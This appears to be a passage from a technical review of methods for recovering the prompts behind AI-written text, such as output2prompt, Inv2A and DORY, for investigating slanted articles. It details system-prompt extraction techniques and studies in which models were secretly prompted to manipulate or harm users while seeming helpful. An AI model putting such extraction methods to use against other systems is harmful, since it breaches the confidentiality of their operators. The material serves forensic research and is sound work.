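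Another prediction has the same problem. The original prompt was "Why do people like Blue Light Therapy?", and Mistral's answer included the words "People like blue light therapy for several reasons". The recovered prompt was "What is blue light therapy used for?", a more ordinary question, even though the answer repeated nearly all of the original one. If the recovery model treated the strike article the same way, it would return a request for a report on the strike and leave out the request to make the union look violent.

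The most worrying prediction for an investigator came from a text Mistral wrote when asked to "Write a point of view on personal privacy". The recovered prompt began "Write a thoughtful and persuasive essay on the importance of personal privacy". The researchers gave it a good rating, 3, because the content was right and only the wording differed. But the original prompt didn't ask for persuasion or say which side to take. Anyone using the recovered prompt to judge intent would conclude that the person wanted to persuade readers, when the persuasion may have come from Mistral.

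### How far the result reaches

The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a model trained with little compute can often recover the subject and general form of a request when a small, known model is answering short prompts from a familiar collection. The paper's example of an article calling France the worst country in the world illustrates a possible use and is not a test result.

Training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the fine-tuned model could learn how Databricks employees phrase things. Suhail and colleagues have since measured how much this matters for their own inverse model by testing it on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The model scored 63 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of shared phrases, after fine-tuning on other ShareGPT prompts, and 26 after fine-tuning on a different collection. The model fine-tuned on the different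 collection still recovered much of the meaning, but a score from a familiar collection clearly overstates how much of the wording a method will recover elsewhere.

Mistral also wrote every text in the Oslo study, and the researchers then asked or trained the same model to recover the prompts. Suhail and colleagues later tested an inverse model based on Qwen on answers from both Qwen and Llama 2. It recovered 65% of prompts exactly from Qwen's answers and 17% from Llama 2's, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell only from 86 to 84. Later work has therefore largely answered whether recovery works across models. An inverse model can often recover the meaning of a short prompt from another model's text, but usually not its exact wording.

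The study also used unedited texts, and there has been less progress on recovering prompts from edited ones. In *IPAD*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) also trained a prompt-recovery model with LoRA, using 45,400 pairs from several collections. They tested their system on machine-paraphrased text, but those tests measured whether it could tell human from machine writing, not whether the recovered prompts were right.

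The biggest gap is that Give and colleagues never tested whether they had read an intention correctly. They only compared recovered prompts with the original ones, and the privacy example shows that a recovered prompt can score well and still give the wrong impression of what someone wanted.

The direction of a slant seems easy to recognise. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 judged whether fabricated evidence supported or opposed a false claim, and it classed about 99% of the items as supporting it. Human experts found the support clear in 90% of cases. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) sorts disinformation into five categories by purpose, such as changing political views and undermining public institutions. Both approaches usefully assess what a text seems designed to do, but neither establishes what its author asked for.

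In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models, acting as judges, detect hidden intentions in single answers. They instructed other models to manipulate users in ten ways, including political and emotional manipulation. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers when told which kind to look for, and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Without that hint, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. If 50 in 1,000 answers were manipulative, even GPT-4.1 with the hint would flag 44 of them along with 95 harmless ones. The judges also saw the user's message, which an investigator with only an article doesn't have.

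The closest test so far is *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026), in which Amram gave models a secret purpose and tried to identify it from their ordinary answers. The six conditions included a system prompt telling the model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and honest, another telling it to love owls, and one condition with no special prompt. Amram then described each possibility to a base model and calculated which description made the answers most probable. This method identified the right one 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% by guessing.

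Language models that were simply asked to choose among the six did no better than guessing. This matters for the Oslo study's zero-shot method because a model may fail to name a purpose that its own probabilities would help to identify. An investigator with a few specific suspicions may do better by comparing how probable the text is under each one than by asking a chatbot what the prompt was.

Amram's method, however, needs the right suspicion on the list and usually many answers written under the same prompt. A vague description can mislead. One that mentioned only a "hidden intention" fitted the answers of the owl-loving model far better than the description of an ordinary assistant did, although the model had only been told to love owls and had nothing to hide. An investigator who tested only that vague description could have wrongly reported a secret agenda.

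Researchers wrote the prompts in these experiments, so the intentions were known. It is harder to test whether a method can identify the aims of someone who published a deceptive article, because those aims are rarely known. Icard and colleagues found articles with leaked instructions, which offer a starting point. A researcher could delete the leaked instructions, apply a method to the remaining text, and compare what it recovers with what was deleted, allowing for instructions that left no trace.

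## Methods for recovering a prompt

One way to recover a prompt is to fine-tune a small model on pairs of prompts and answers, as the Oslo researchers did. The choice of method depends on whether an investigator has a single text, several texts that a model wrote from the same prompt, or some access to that model as well. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on prompts of a sentence or two, so the scores may not hold for full news articles.

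Three measures recur in the tests, and a perfect recovery scores 100 on each. Exact match is the share of prompts that a method recovers word for word. BLEU measures how much of the phrasing in the recovered prompt matches the original. Cosine similarity measures how close the two prompts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the score rises as the two lists, treated as vectors, get closer to pointing in the same direction. The scale depends heavily on the embedding model. In an early version of their paper, Li and Klabjan scored the same recovered prompts at 90.1 with one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 with another, so cosine scores are comparable only within a single test.

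### Several texts from one prompt

If a model answers the same prompt many times, details that come from the prompt tend to appear in most of the answers, while details that the model made up vary. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, built output2prompt to learn from sets of answers like these. Later researchers often use it as a baseline. It works in four steps:

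1. The forward model, Llama 2 Chat in the main test, writes 64 answers to each of 30,000 training prompts. A temperature of 1.5 makes the answers differ, and each one stops after at most 64 tokens.
2. An encoder, a network that turns text into lists of numbers, reads each answer separately.
3. The program joins the results end to end.
4. A decoder, a second network, reads the joined lists and writes a prompt. Training adjusts both networks to make the original prompt more probable.

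With $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the decoder receives

$$h = \mathrm{Enc}(y_1) \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_2) \oplus \dots \oplus \mathrm{Enc}(y_n)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining end to end. Reading the answers separately saves a lot of computation, because an encoder compares every token it reads with every other. Sixty-four answers of 64 tokens contain 4,096 tokens, or about 16.8 million pairs if the encoder reads them together. Separately, they contain only 262,144. In a test with 16 answers, this cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes and made training about four times as fast. It cost some accuracy: an encoder that read all the answers together recovered 25.0% of prompts exactly, compared with 21.1%.

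On 1,000 new prompts from the same collection, output2prompt had a cosine similarity of 96.7 and a BLEU score of 56.8, in addition to the 21.1% exact match rate. With only two answers, it beat the logit-based method of Morris and colleagues on cosine similarity. Going from 64 answers to 256 barely helped. Variety mattered more than those extra answers, as BLEU fell to 45.0 at a temperature of 1, where the answers are more alike.

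The method did much worse on unfamiliar prompts. On ShareGPT, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, its BLEU score was 2.5 and it recovered almost no prompts exactly, although cosine similarity was still 84.2. A little fine-tuning on ShareGPT prompts raised BLEU only to 7.5. Fine-tuning helped more on a collection of prompts written by a language model, raising BLEU from 4.4 to 29.5.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a version to recover system prompts of about 200 tokens. The recovered prompts averaged 173 tokens when the originals averaged 108, and 204 when the originals averaged 433. The length of a recovered prompt may therefore reflect the training data more than the original.

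Even 64 answers can't reveal an instruction that never took effect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historical analyst until a user enters "CHANGE", and then as a futuristic technologist. If no one enters that word, every answer is written as the historical analyst. The template behind the Epstein article similarly required the model to discuss French economic problems only if the source did.

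#### Reverse prompt engineering

Few investigators will ever have 64 answers to one prompt. Li and Klabjan's reverse prompt engineering uses five and needs no training. The final version of the paper, published at the EMNLP conference in 2025, borrows its search from genetic algorithms, which keep the best candidates in each round and modify them to make new ones:

1. Show GPT-3.5 the five answers and ask for five candidate prompts.
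2. Run each candidate and compare the new answer with the five originals.
3. For each candidate, ask the model how the new answer differs from the originals, and have it revise the prompt accordingly.
4. Run and score the five revised prompts, then keep the best five of the ten.
5. Do this for five rounds and return the prompt with the highest score.

The comparison uses ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. A candidate's score is the average of its mean and its highest similarity to the originals:

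$$s = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_5) + \max(s_1,\dots,s_5)}{2}$$

If the new answer scores 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60 against the five originals, the mean is 0.42 and the maximum is 0.60. The candidate's score is the average of the two, 0.51. The score includes the maximum because a good prompt may produce an answer close to one original and unlike the rest. In Li and Klabjan's tests, the combination worked better than either alone.

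On a varied set of 100 prompts, Li and Klabjan report an average cosine similarity of 80.1 for answers written by GPT-3.5 and 78.6 for answers by Llama 2 Chat. Across three such sets, their method beat output2prompt by an average of 9.5% for GPT-3.5 and 5.1% for Llama 2 Chat. Maths problems were relatively easy to recover because models tend to repeat the question. Prompts with detailed restrictions, such as "do not write explanations", were the hardest.

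In one of these hard cases, a system prompt told the model to act as an artist and use only keyboard characters to draw whatever object the user named. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat. The recovered prompt asked for a drawing of a cat, which correctly describes the answers but omits the general instruction to draw any object the user names.

The search takes 230 calls to a language model and about 130,000 tokens to recover one prompt. Training output2prompt took 1.92 million answers, so the search uses fewer calls in total when there are fewer than about 8,000 prompts to recover.

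Like instruction backtranslation, the search can produce prompts for human-written texts that never had one. Li and Klabjan ran it on the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets", then adapted the recovered prompts to write songs on other themes. Students preferred these songs to ones written from a standard template in 31 of 42 votes.

With only one article, the revision step can also add details to the prompt that the model made up, such as an injured security guard in the strike article. This happens because the step is meant to remove differences between the new text and the original.

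### One text

Ye, Hu and colleagues compared several methods when only one answer was available. Llama 2 Chat wrote the answers, and the scores are averages over eight collections of prompts:

| Method | Exact match | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, shown four examples | 0.8% | 15.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o, shown four examples | 4.3% | 26.8 | 75.3 |
| output2prompt | 4.0% | 35.3 | 77.1 |
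| Inv2A | 10.4% | 41.8 | 82.1 |

Inv2A, the researchers' own method, also needs the forward model's parameters. With one answer, output2prompt's exact-match score was less than a fifth of its score in its original test, which used 64 answers.

Recovering a prompt from one text is harder than recovering it from 64, but the missing 63 answers don't explain all of that drop. The two tests also used different prompts and answer lengths, and computed cosine similarity with different embedding models. Some of the eight collections contain prompts that dictate the answer's format or reasoning, which are harder to recover. In the original test, two answers were enough for a cosine similarity above 93.5, so the method could often recover the prompt's general meaning without a large set of answers.

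#### Training on single answers

GPT-4o needed only four examples to match output2prompt on exact recovery, so it is worth knowing how much training adds. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, trained a T5 model, the same kind that output2prompt uses, to recover prompts from single GPT-4 answers. (They also developed a version for images.) They then improved it with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. The reward $R$ for a recovered prompt depended on its BLEU score $b$, measured from 0 to 1:

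$$R = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } b > 0.5 \\ -(1-b) & \text{if } b \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A recovered prompt with a BLEU score of 0.6 received a reward of 0.6, and one with a score of 0.4 received a reward of -0.6. The reward did not depend on whether the prompt reproduced the answer, because one prompt can produce very different answers, which would make training unstable.

They tested it on Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of general instructions, and RetrievalQA, a collection of questions:

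| Method | BLEU, instructions | Cosine, instructions | BLEU, questions | Cosine, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 38.3 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 73.8 |
| Trained model | 58.9 | 76.8 | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Trained model with reinforcement learning | 59.3 | 77.1 | 62.7 | 77.3 |

Training helped far more with wording than with meaning, especially for questions. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because GPT-4o mini received no examples, and three examples considerably improved word overlap in the Oslo study. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference for instructions and a modest difference for questions. Ye, Zhu and colleagues argue that small changes in wording can matter more than the averages suggest, but their evidence is a handful of examples.

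One of those examples does show what training can add. GPT-4 had rewritten "He was always helpful" as "He consistently demonstrated a helpful nature." When asked for the prompt, GPT-3.5 produced "Did he always show a helpful nature?" The trained model recovered a request to edit a sentence, and came close to the original sentence with "He was always very helpful". But its version asked for a more concise sentence, when the user had asked for a more effective one.

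The rewritten sentence contains no sign that it was edited from another one. The trained model presumably recovered the editing task because its training data contained similar requests. The training prompts act as a Bayesian prior, so a model that had seen only propaganda prompts would tend to recover propaganda prompts even from fair articles.

#### Previous-token prediction

Previous-token prediction also recovers a prompt from one text, but Suhail and colleagues start with a new model instead of one that already knows English. They need to be able to query the forward model, though they don't need its parameters or logits. In the main test, the forward model was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model with 600 million parameters:

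1. **Probe the forward model.** Give it each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a starting point and let it continue to a length of 256 tokens. One pass produces about 38 million tokens and takes about an hour on an A100.
2. **Reverse the texts.** Split each text into tokens and put them in the opposite order, so "The strike ended today" becomes "today ended strike The".
3. **Train from scratch.** Start with random parameters and train the inverse model to predict the next token of each reversed text, which is the previous token of the original. Each pass uses newly generated texts.
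4. **Fine-tune.** Have the forward model answer 400 real prompts, join each prompt to its answer and reverse the whole sequence. The inverse model then learns to continue from an answer back into a prompt.

To recover a prompt, the program reverses the text, lets the inverse model continue it, and reverses the continuation. If the prompt has $n$ tokens, the inverse model writes it from last to first:

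$$P(x \mid y) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{t+1}, \dots, x_n, y)$$

The artificial texts are essential. With only the 400 real prompts, the inverse model failed to learn the task.

Suhail and colleagues describe the result as "near-exact" reconstruction. They tested it on 100 ShareGPT prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens and ran two other methods on the same prompts:

| Measure | Previous-token prediction | output2prompt | Reverse prompt engineering |
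|---|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 64.8 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 21.0 | 0.3 |
| BLEU | 63.1 | 40.6 | 2.4 |
| ROUGE-L | 67.0 | 69.9 | 11.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 89.4 | 65.3 |
| BERTScore | 80.7 | 84.1 | 51.0 |

The "exact match" scores in the first row are higher than the token F1 scores in all three columns, so they can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word. An identical prompt has a token F1 of 100, and no prompt can score below zero, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the share of identical prompts. With Llama 2 as the forward model, the gap is wider, with an exact match of 17 and a token F1 of 12. The paper defines exact match as complete identity, but the figure must measure something looser, perhaps the share of tokens in the right position. If token F1 has its usual meaning, at most 64% of the recovered prompts were identical to the originals.

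Previous-token prediction still recovered wording much better than output2prompt, even though output2prompt had trained on 30,000 other prompts before fine-tuning on the same 400. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L and on the last two measures, which compare meaning, but with 100 test prompts those differences could be due to chance. The distributions of scores suggest that previous-token prediction often recovers a prompt almost perfectly and sometimes misses badly. An investigator who wants to recover the task and its constraints may prefer a method that gets reasonably close more often.

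Reverse prompt engineering did badly here partly because it looks for prompts that reproduce the answer. Answers generated from its recovered prompts had a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the original answers, about the same as for previous-token prediction, but the recovered prompts had a similarity of only 65.3 to the original prompts.

The test was also easier than a real investigation, because the model's text could contain clues that a published article is unlikely to have. In one printed example, a user asks for steps to create an advertising campaign on Pinterest. The model's text begins by continuing the user's message, with "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take", and then answers it. The inverse model works backwards, so it reaches this continuation last, right before it writes the prompt.

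The failures matter more than the averages for inferring a user's intent. One user asked whether it was appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors, which may be illegal. The recovered prompt was instead a question about how to "reduce the difficulty level in the market" for a product that was "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". Another user asked for a trading strategy "with code", and the recovered prompt omitted the request for code.

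Sampling the inverse model several times produces different candidate prompts. Suhail and colleagues list seven prompts recovered from an answer about finding out competitors' prices. The third is identical to the original, while others are about attracting clients or the weaknesses of a pricing strategy. An investigator would not have the original for comparison, so they would need another way to choose among the candidates.

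### The forward model as well

Someone who has downloaded the forward model can use the model itself as well as the text it generates. Inv2A, the most successful method in the single-answer comparison, has the forward model write the recovered prompt. Ye, Hu and colleagues reason that a model that has learned to turn prompts into answers already contains much of what it needs to do the reverse. But giving the model the answer directly doesn't work. In a trial with GPT-2, prompts recovered this way had a BLEU score of only 4.75.

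They therefore put a small trainable encoder, taken from T5, in front of the forward model. The encoder reads the answer, and a projection layer converts the encoder's output into embeddings like those the forward model normally receives for a prompt's tokens. The forward model then writes the recovered prompt, and its parameters never change.

Training starts with contrastive alignment, which teaches the encoder to give similar representations to different answers from the same prompt. For an answer $y$, another answer $y^+$ from the same prompt, and a collection $U$ of answers to compare, it minimises

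$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(y,\,y^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{y' \in U} e^{\mathrm{sim}(y,\,y')/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose the strike article's similarity divided by $\tau$ is 2 for another article from the same prompt, and 1 and 0 for two unrelated articles. The matching article gets 66.5% of the total, for a loss of 0.41. If training raises the 2 to 4, the matching article's share rises to 93.6% and the loss falls to 0.07.

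The second stage is ordinary supervised training on answers paired with their prompts. It trains the projection alone on a fifth of the data, then the encoder and projection together on the rest. For each of the eight collections, Ye, Hu and colleagues used 15,000 prompts for training and 500 for testing, with four answers per prompt. Training took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs. Inv2A matched output2prompt with 20% to 30% of the data.

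Given one answer per prompt, Inv2A recovered 10.43% of prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 41.78. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored it 74.5, against 59.5 for output2prompt. Given eight answers per system prompt, Inv2A scored 94.2 with the judge but recovered only 0.4% of the prompts exactly. The method usually finds the general content of a long prompt but almost never its full wording.

Reusing the forward model turns out to matter less than the name suggests (Inv2A is short for Invariant Inverse Attacker, after the idea that prompts and answers share a stable internal representation). Ye, Hu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system in a further test:

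| Version | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.2 | 6.7% |
| Qwen2 in place of the forward model | 33.4 | 6.6% |
| No contrastive alignment | 33.9 | 6.4% |
| No encoder; forward model fine-tuned with LoRA | 26.5 | 3.9% |
| Full method, with an extra search | 36.0 | 7.1% |

Replacing the forward model with Qwen2 lowered the BLEU score by less than two points. An investigator who suspects a closed model could therefore try the same design with an open one, but would still need answers from the suspected model for training. Fine-tuning the forward model without the encoder, much as the Oslo researchers did, gave clearly worse results. The extra search gave a small gain. It rewrites the text several ways, recovers a prompt from each version and keeps the prompt that makes the original text most probable.

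#### Using the model's uncertainty

DORY needs the probability of each token in the text, not the model's parameters. Gao and colleagues measured a token's uncertainty as the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$u_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A token with a probability of 90% has an uncertainty of 0.11 nats, and one with a probability of 3% has 3.5. They found that tokens appearing in both the prompt and the answer were 40% to 61% less uncertain, on average, than tokens appearing only in the answer. DORY uses that difference to improve a first guess:

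1. **Draft.** Show the model some answers with their prompts, then ask for the prompt behind the new answer.
2. **Hint.** Have the model pick out a key sentence from the answer, and keep the tokens in it that are less uncertain than the answer's average.
3. **Noise.** Run the draft prompt and extract a hint from the new answer in the same way. Any token in this second hint but not in the first counts as noise.
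4. **Revision.** Give the model the answer, the draft, the hint and the noise, and ask for an improved prompt.

Gao and colleagues tested DORY on 10,000 prompts from each of three collections. These are the GPT-3.5 results for two of them, general instructions and maths:

| Measure | Draft only | With hint | With hint and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1, general | 28.4 | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| ROUGE-L, general | 48.1 | 48.5 | 47.7 |
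| BLEU-1, maths | 23.9 | 45.2 | 49.2 |
| ROUGE-L, maths | 53.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 |

BLEU-1 measures the share of the recovered prompt's words that appear in the original, so cutting unnecessary words raises it. For general instructions, BLEU-1 rose by half while ROUGE-L hardly moved, which suggests that DORY mainly shortened the drafts. Both scores clearly improved for maths prompts, where the answers tend to repeat terms from the question. With Llama 2, ROUGE-L for general instructions also rose, from 39.2 to 43.5.

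The hint would probably be a poor guide to slant. In the strike article, "dockworkers" is likely to have low uncertainty, since the prompt names them. In the earlier calculation, "mob" was strong evidence of the slanted instruction, but its probability was only 3%, so DORY would probably leave it out of the hint.

DORY is also unsuitable for most found articles, even if the investigator has the forward model. The probabilities it uses depend on the original prompt, so an investigator who doesn't know the prompt can't compute them from the finished text. Someone must have saved them when the model wrote the article.

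### Texts by other models

An inverse model learns from texts by particular forward models, and a found article may come from a different one. In each case in this table, recovery was worse when the writer changed:

| Method | Texts per prompt | Original writer | BLEU | Other writer | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output2prompt | 64 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 56.8 | GPT-3.5 | 33.4 |
| output2prompt | 64 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 56.8 | Gemma 2B | 31.0 |
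| Inv2A | 1 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 41.8 | Llama 2 13B | 40.4 |
| Inv2A | 1 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 41.8 | Qwen2 7B | 27.0 |
| Previous-token prediction | 1 | Qwen3 0.6B | 63.1 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 17 |

The drop was small when the new model came from the same family and version as the original, as with the two Llama 2 models. Previous-token prediction lost the most wording, probably because it works with exact tokens and the original and new models split text differently.

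As with previous-token prediction, changing models hurt the recovery of wording much more than the recovery of meaning. When output2prompt moved from Llama 2 to GPT-3.5, its exact match fell from 21.1% to 9.0%, but cosine similarity fell only from 96.7 to 93.0. For the system-prompt version, moving from GPT-3.5 to Qwen1.5 cut BLEU from 37.2 to 12.6 but cosine similarity only from 98.2 to 97.3.

A method can score well on average and still produce some useless recoveries. Given Gemma's answers to "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?", output2prompt produced a multiple-choice question whose options included Poseidon and "Sea serpent". It recovered the original question almost word for word from GPT-3.5's answers.

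Ye, Zhu and colleagues report that their model, trained on GPT-4's answers, recovered nearly all the core keywords of the prompts behind texts by Claude 3 Haiku. Keywords may be enough to identify a prompt's topic, but they don't necessarily reveal its slant.

In a real investigation, the kind of prompt is likely to be unfamiliar as well as the writer. Ye, Hu and colleagues tested this combination with prompts from Anthropic HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. These are the BLEU scores for single answers:

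| Writer | output2prompt | GPT-4o, shown four examples | Inv2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.4 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.3 | 19.2 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.0 | 10.1 | 11.5 |

GPT-4o did nearly as well as Inv2A with all four writers, and it recovered more prompts exactly with two of them. But on prompts like those in the training data, Inv2A scored much higher than Qwen2 (27.0 BLEU against 15.3). Training is worthwhile when the investigator can collect prompts like the unknown one. Otherwise, asking a strong general-purpose model works almost as well and is much easier. Current models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

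### Choosing a method for a found article

For an article of unknown origin, a sensible order is:

1. **Look for direct evidence and related texts.** Search the article for leaked instructions, then look for its source and for other articles on the same site.
2. **Work out how any related articles are connected.** If they look like several answers to the same prompt, use reverse prompt engineering on the whole group. If they look like different sources rewritten with the same template, ask a general-purpose model which instructions they seem to share. This is closer to recovering a system prompt, where the hidden instruction stays the same and the rest of the prompt changes.
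3. **With a single article, start with a strong general-purpose model.** Show it several news stories with their original prompts, including both neutral and slanted requests, and ask for about ten different candidates.
4. **Train an inverse model only if there is a plausible forward model.** Have that model write several thousand news articles from prompts of the kind under investigation, again both neutral and slanted. Use the Inv2A design if the necessary computing power is available, or LoRA fine-tuning as in the Oslo study if it isn't. If several forward models are plausible, include articles from each.
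5. **Use probabilities only if someone saved them.** DORY and logit-based inversion won't work without them. SODA can, but it rarely recovers more than a few tokens from text alone.
6. **Revise the candidates cautiously.** Run each one through the most plausible forward model and compare the result with the article. Stop revising when the changes only add names, figures or incidents from the article, and keep every candidate that still fits, especially if they disagree about the slant.

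## Judging whether a recovered prompt is right

A recovery method may return several plausible prompts for one article, and an investigator has to decide how far to trust them. Most published scores compare recovered prompts with the originals, which an investigator doesn't have. These scores measure how well a method did on a particular test set, but they can't confirm that any one recovered prompt is right.

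### Counting shared words

Exact match counts a recovered prompt as correct only if it is identical to the original. The Oslo model recovered "What is the nickname for Spokane, Washington?" with "of" instead of "for". This fails on exact match, although Give and colleagues gave it full marks when rating it by hand. Liu and colleagues left exact match and BLEU out of their results because both scores were zero or close to it.

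BLEU gives partial credit for shared phrases:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the recovered prompt that also occur in the original. $B$ lowers the score if the recovered prompt is shorter than the original, and is 1 otherwise. In the Spokane question, 6 of the 7 words match, along with 4 of the 6 pairs, 2 of the 5 triples and 1 of the 4 four-word sequences. The score is about 0.49, which is low for a question that means the same as the original.

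ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both prompts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has $L$ words, and the two prompts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The two Spokane questions have seven words each and share six in order, so the score is 12/14, or 6/7.

The Oslo paper's imagined request, "Generate an article on why France is the worst country in the world", has 13 words. If a method recovers it with "best" in place of "worst", 12 words still match in order and ROUGE-L is 12/13, even though the request now has the opposite purpose. A recovery with the right purpose can do far worse:

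| Original | Recovered prompt | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickname "for" Spokane | Nickname "of" Spokane | 0.49 | 0.86 | Yes |
| France is the worst country | France is the best country | 0.76 | 0.92 | No |
| France is the worst country | "Write a piece arguing that no country is worse than France" | 0 | 0.08 | Yes |

The reversed request scores higher on both measures than the harmless change of preposition, partly because one wrong word lowers the score less in a longer prompt. One wrong word in a 40-word prompt would leave ROUGE-L at 0.975. The slant of an instruction often depends on a word or two, so an investigator who cares about slant can learn very little from these scores.

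### Comparing meanings

BERTScore allows for different wording. A language model turns each token of both prompts into a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. BERTScore then pairs each token with the most similar one in the other prompt and averages the similarities.

In the Oslo study, BERTScore rose only from 0.95 to 0.97 while the other measures rose sharply. The method that scored 0.95 ranked near the bottom in the researchers' own ratings. The scale also varies between studies, and Suhail and colleagues report values from 51 to 84 out of 100 for a measure of the same type. A BERTScore therefore means little without the score of an unrelated prompt from the same test.

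Embedding cosine similarity turns each whole prompt into one vector:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This handles paraphrases better than word counts do, but prompts about the same subject tend to have similar vectors even when they ask for different things. Liu and colleagues give three examples from their experiments on rewriting sentences in a particular style. They report the cube of the cosine, and the last column undoes the cubing:

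| Style requested | Recovered prompt | ROUGE-L | Cosine cubed | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mother's | The same request, but for a son's style | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| A businessman's | A request for more concise and formal text | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| A doctor's | A request to focus on cultural exchange and innovation | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

They consider only the businessman answer acceptable, yet the answer with the wrong family member scored higher on both measures. The answer about cultural exchange has almost nothing to do with doctors, but its cosine similarity is still 0.89.

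Researchers also use different measures, which makes it hard to rank methods across papers. Li and Klabjan rely on cosine similarity, for example, while Gao and colleagues combine three word-based measures with an embedding score.

### Asking a model or a person

A language model can judge the recovered prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts were likely to produce similar outputs, and counted the share of "yes" answers. They allowed "unclear" as an answer to reduce false positives. This comes closer to testing functional equivalence than comparing the wording does, but the judge only predicts what the prompts would produce. "Similar" is also vague, since two reports on the same strike are similar for most purposes even if only one of them blames the union.

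*Propaganda AI* (2025) uses a stricter test, counting two answers as equivalent only if each entails the other. GPT-4o mini judges entailment in both directions. This is too strict for whole news articles, since two articles generated from the same prompt will contain different invented details. It works better on single instructions. A request for a report that makes the union look violent implies a request for a report, but the reverse isn't true, so a recovered prompt that omits the slant fails the test.

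People can recognise a good paraphrase, as the Oslo researchers did with the Spokane question. But they also gave the personal-privacy prompt a good rating, even though it added a request to persuade. Their scale combined subject, form and purpose into one number. It would be better to ask a separate question about each, and to use at least two raters who don't know which method produced the prompt.

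### Running the prompt again

Regeneration replaces the judge's prediction with an actual run. Suhail and colleagues scored the recovered prompts against the originals, then ran them and scored the new answers against the original answers. These are the cosine similarities for 100 ShareGPT prompts:

| Method | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token prediction | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| output2prompt, trained on 30,000 prompts and fine-tuned on 400 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
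| output2prompt, trained on the 400 only | 87.0 | 70.6 |
| Reverse prompt engineering | 65.3 | 88.8 |

The two versions of output2prompt are only 2 points apart on prompts but 16 points apart on answers, so prompts that look almost equally good can produce quite different results. Reverse prompt engineering has a narrow lead on answers, but its score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the lead means little. The answer scores in the right-hand column are useful to a company that wants to reproduce a competitor's output, but an investigator who wants to know what someone asked for needs the prompt score, which isn't available in a real case.

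A close match between texts is weak evidence that a recovered prompt is right unless other prompts produce worse matches. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) uses a comparison that would suit prompt recovery. It measures how much two models' stories differ when given the same prompt, then compares one model's story with the other model's stories from the three most similar prompts in the collection. Similar prompts make a harder test than random ones because any two stories about a lighthouse, for example, will have a lot in common.

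An investigator could do the same with a recovered prompt, but should choose the rival prompts by hand. According to the study, prompts with similar wording don't necessarily set the same task. For the strike article, the most useful rival is the same request without the slant.

### The Kaggle contest

In 2024, the machine-learning platform Kaggle ran a contest called "LLM Prompt Recovery", whose results show how poorly a similarity score can measure prompt recovery. The organisers had used Gemma, a family of open Google models, to rewrite more than 1,300 texts. Competitors' programs received each original text with its rewritten version and had to return the instruction. According to payanotty (2024), in *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*, the only example competitors could see was a request to turn a passage into a sea shanty, so they had to make their own training data. Programs had nine hours for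 the whole set, or less than 25 seconds per text, according to *Business Understanding*.

The organisers scored each answer by cosine similarity cubed, using the embedding model sentence-t5-base. They cubed it because wrong answers score too high on plain cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.94 becomes 0.83 and a cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.51, so the gap between them grows from 0.14 to 0.32.

| Submission | Score |
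|---|---|
| The original text itself | 0.38 |
| Mixtral, a large open model, before any tuning of its prompt | 0.52 |
| "Improve the text to this." for every text | 0.60 |
| A longer fixed sentence for every text | 0.63 |
| Four fine-tuned models, with their answers joined together | 0.65 |
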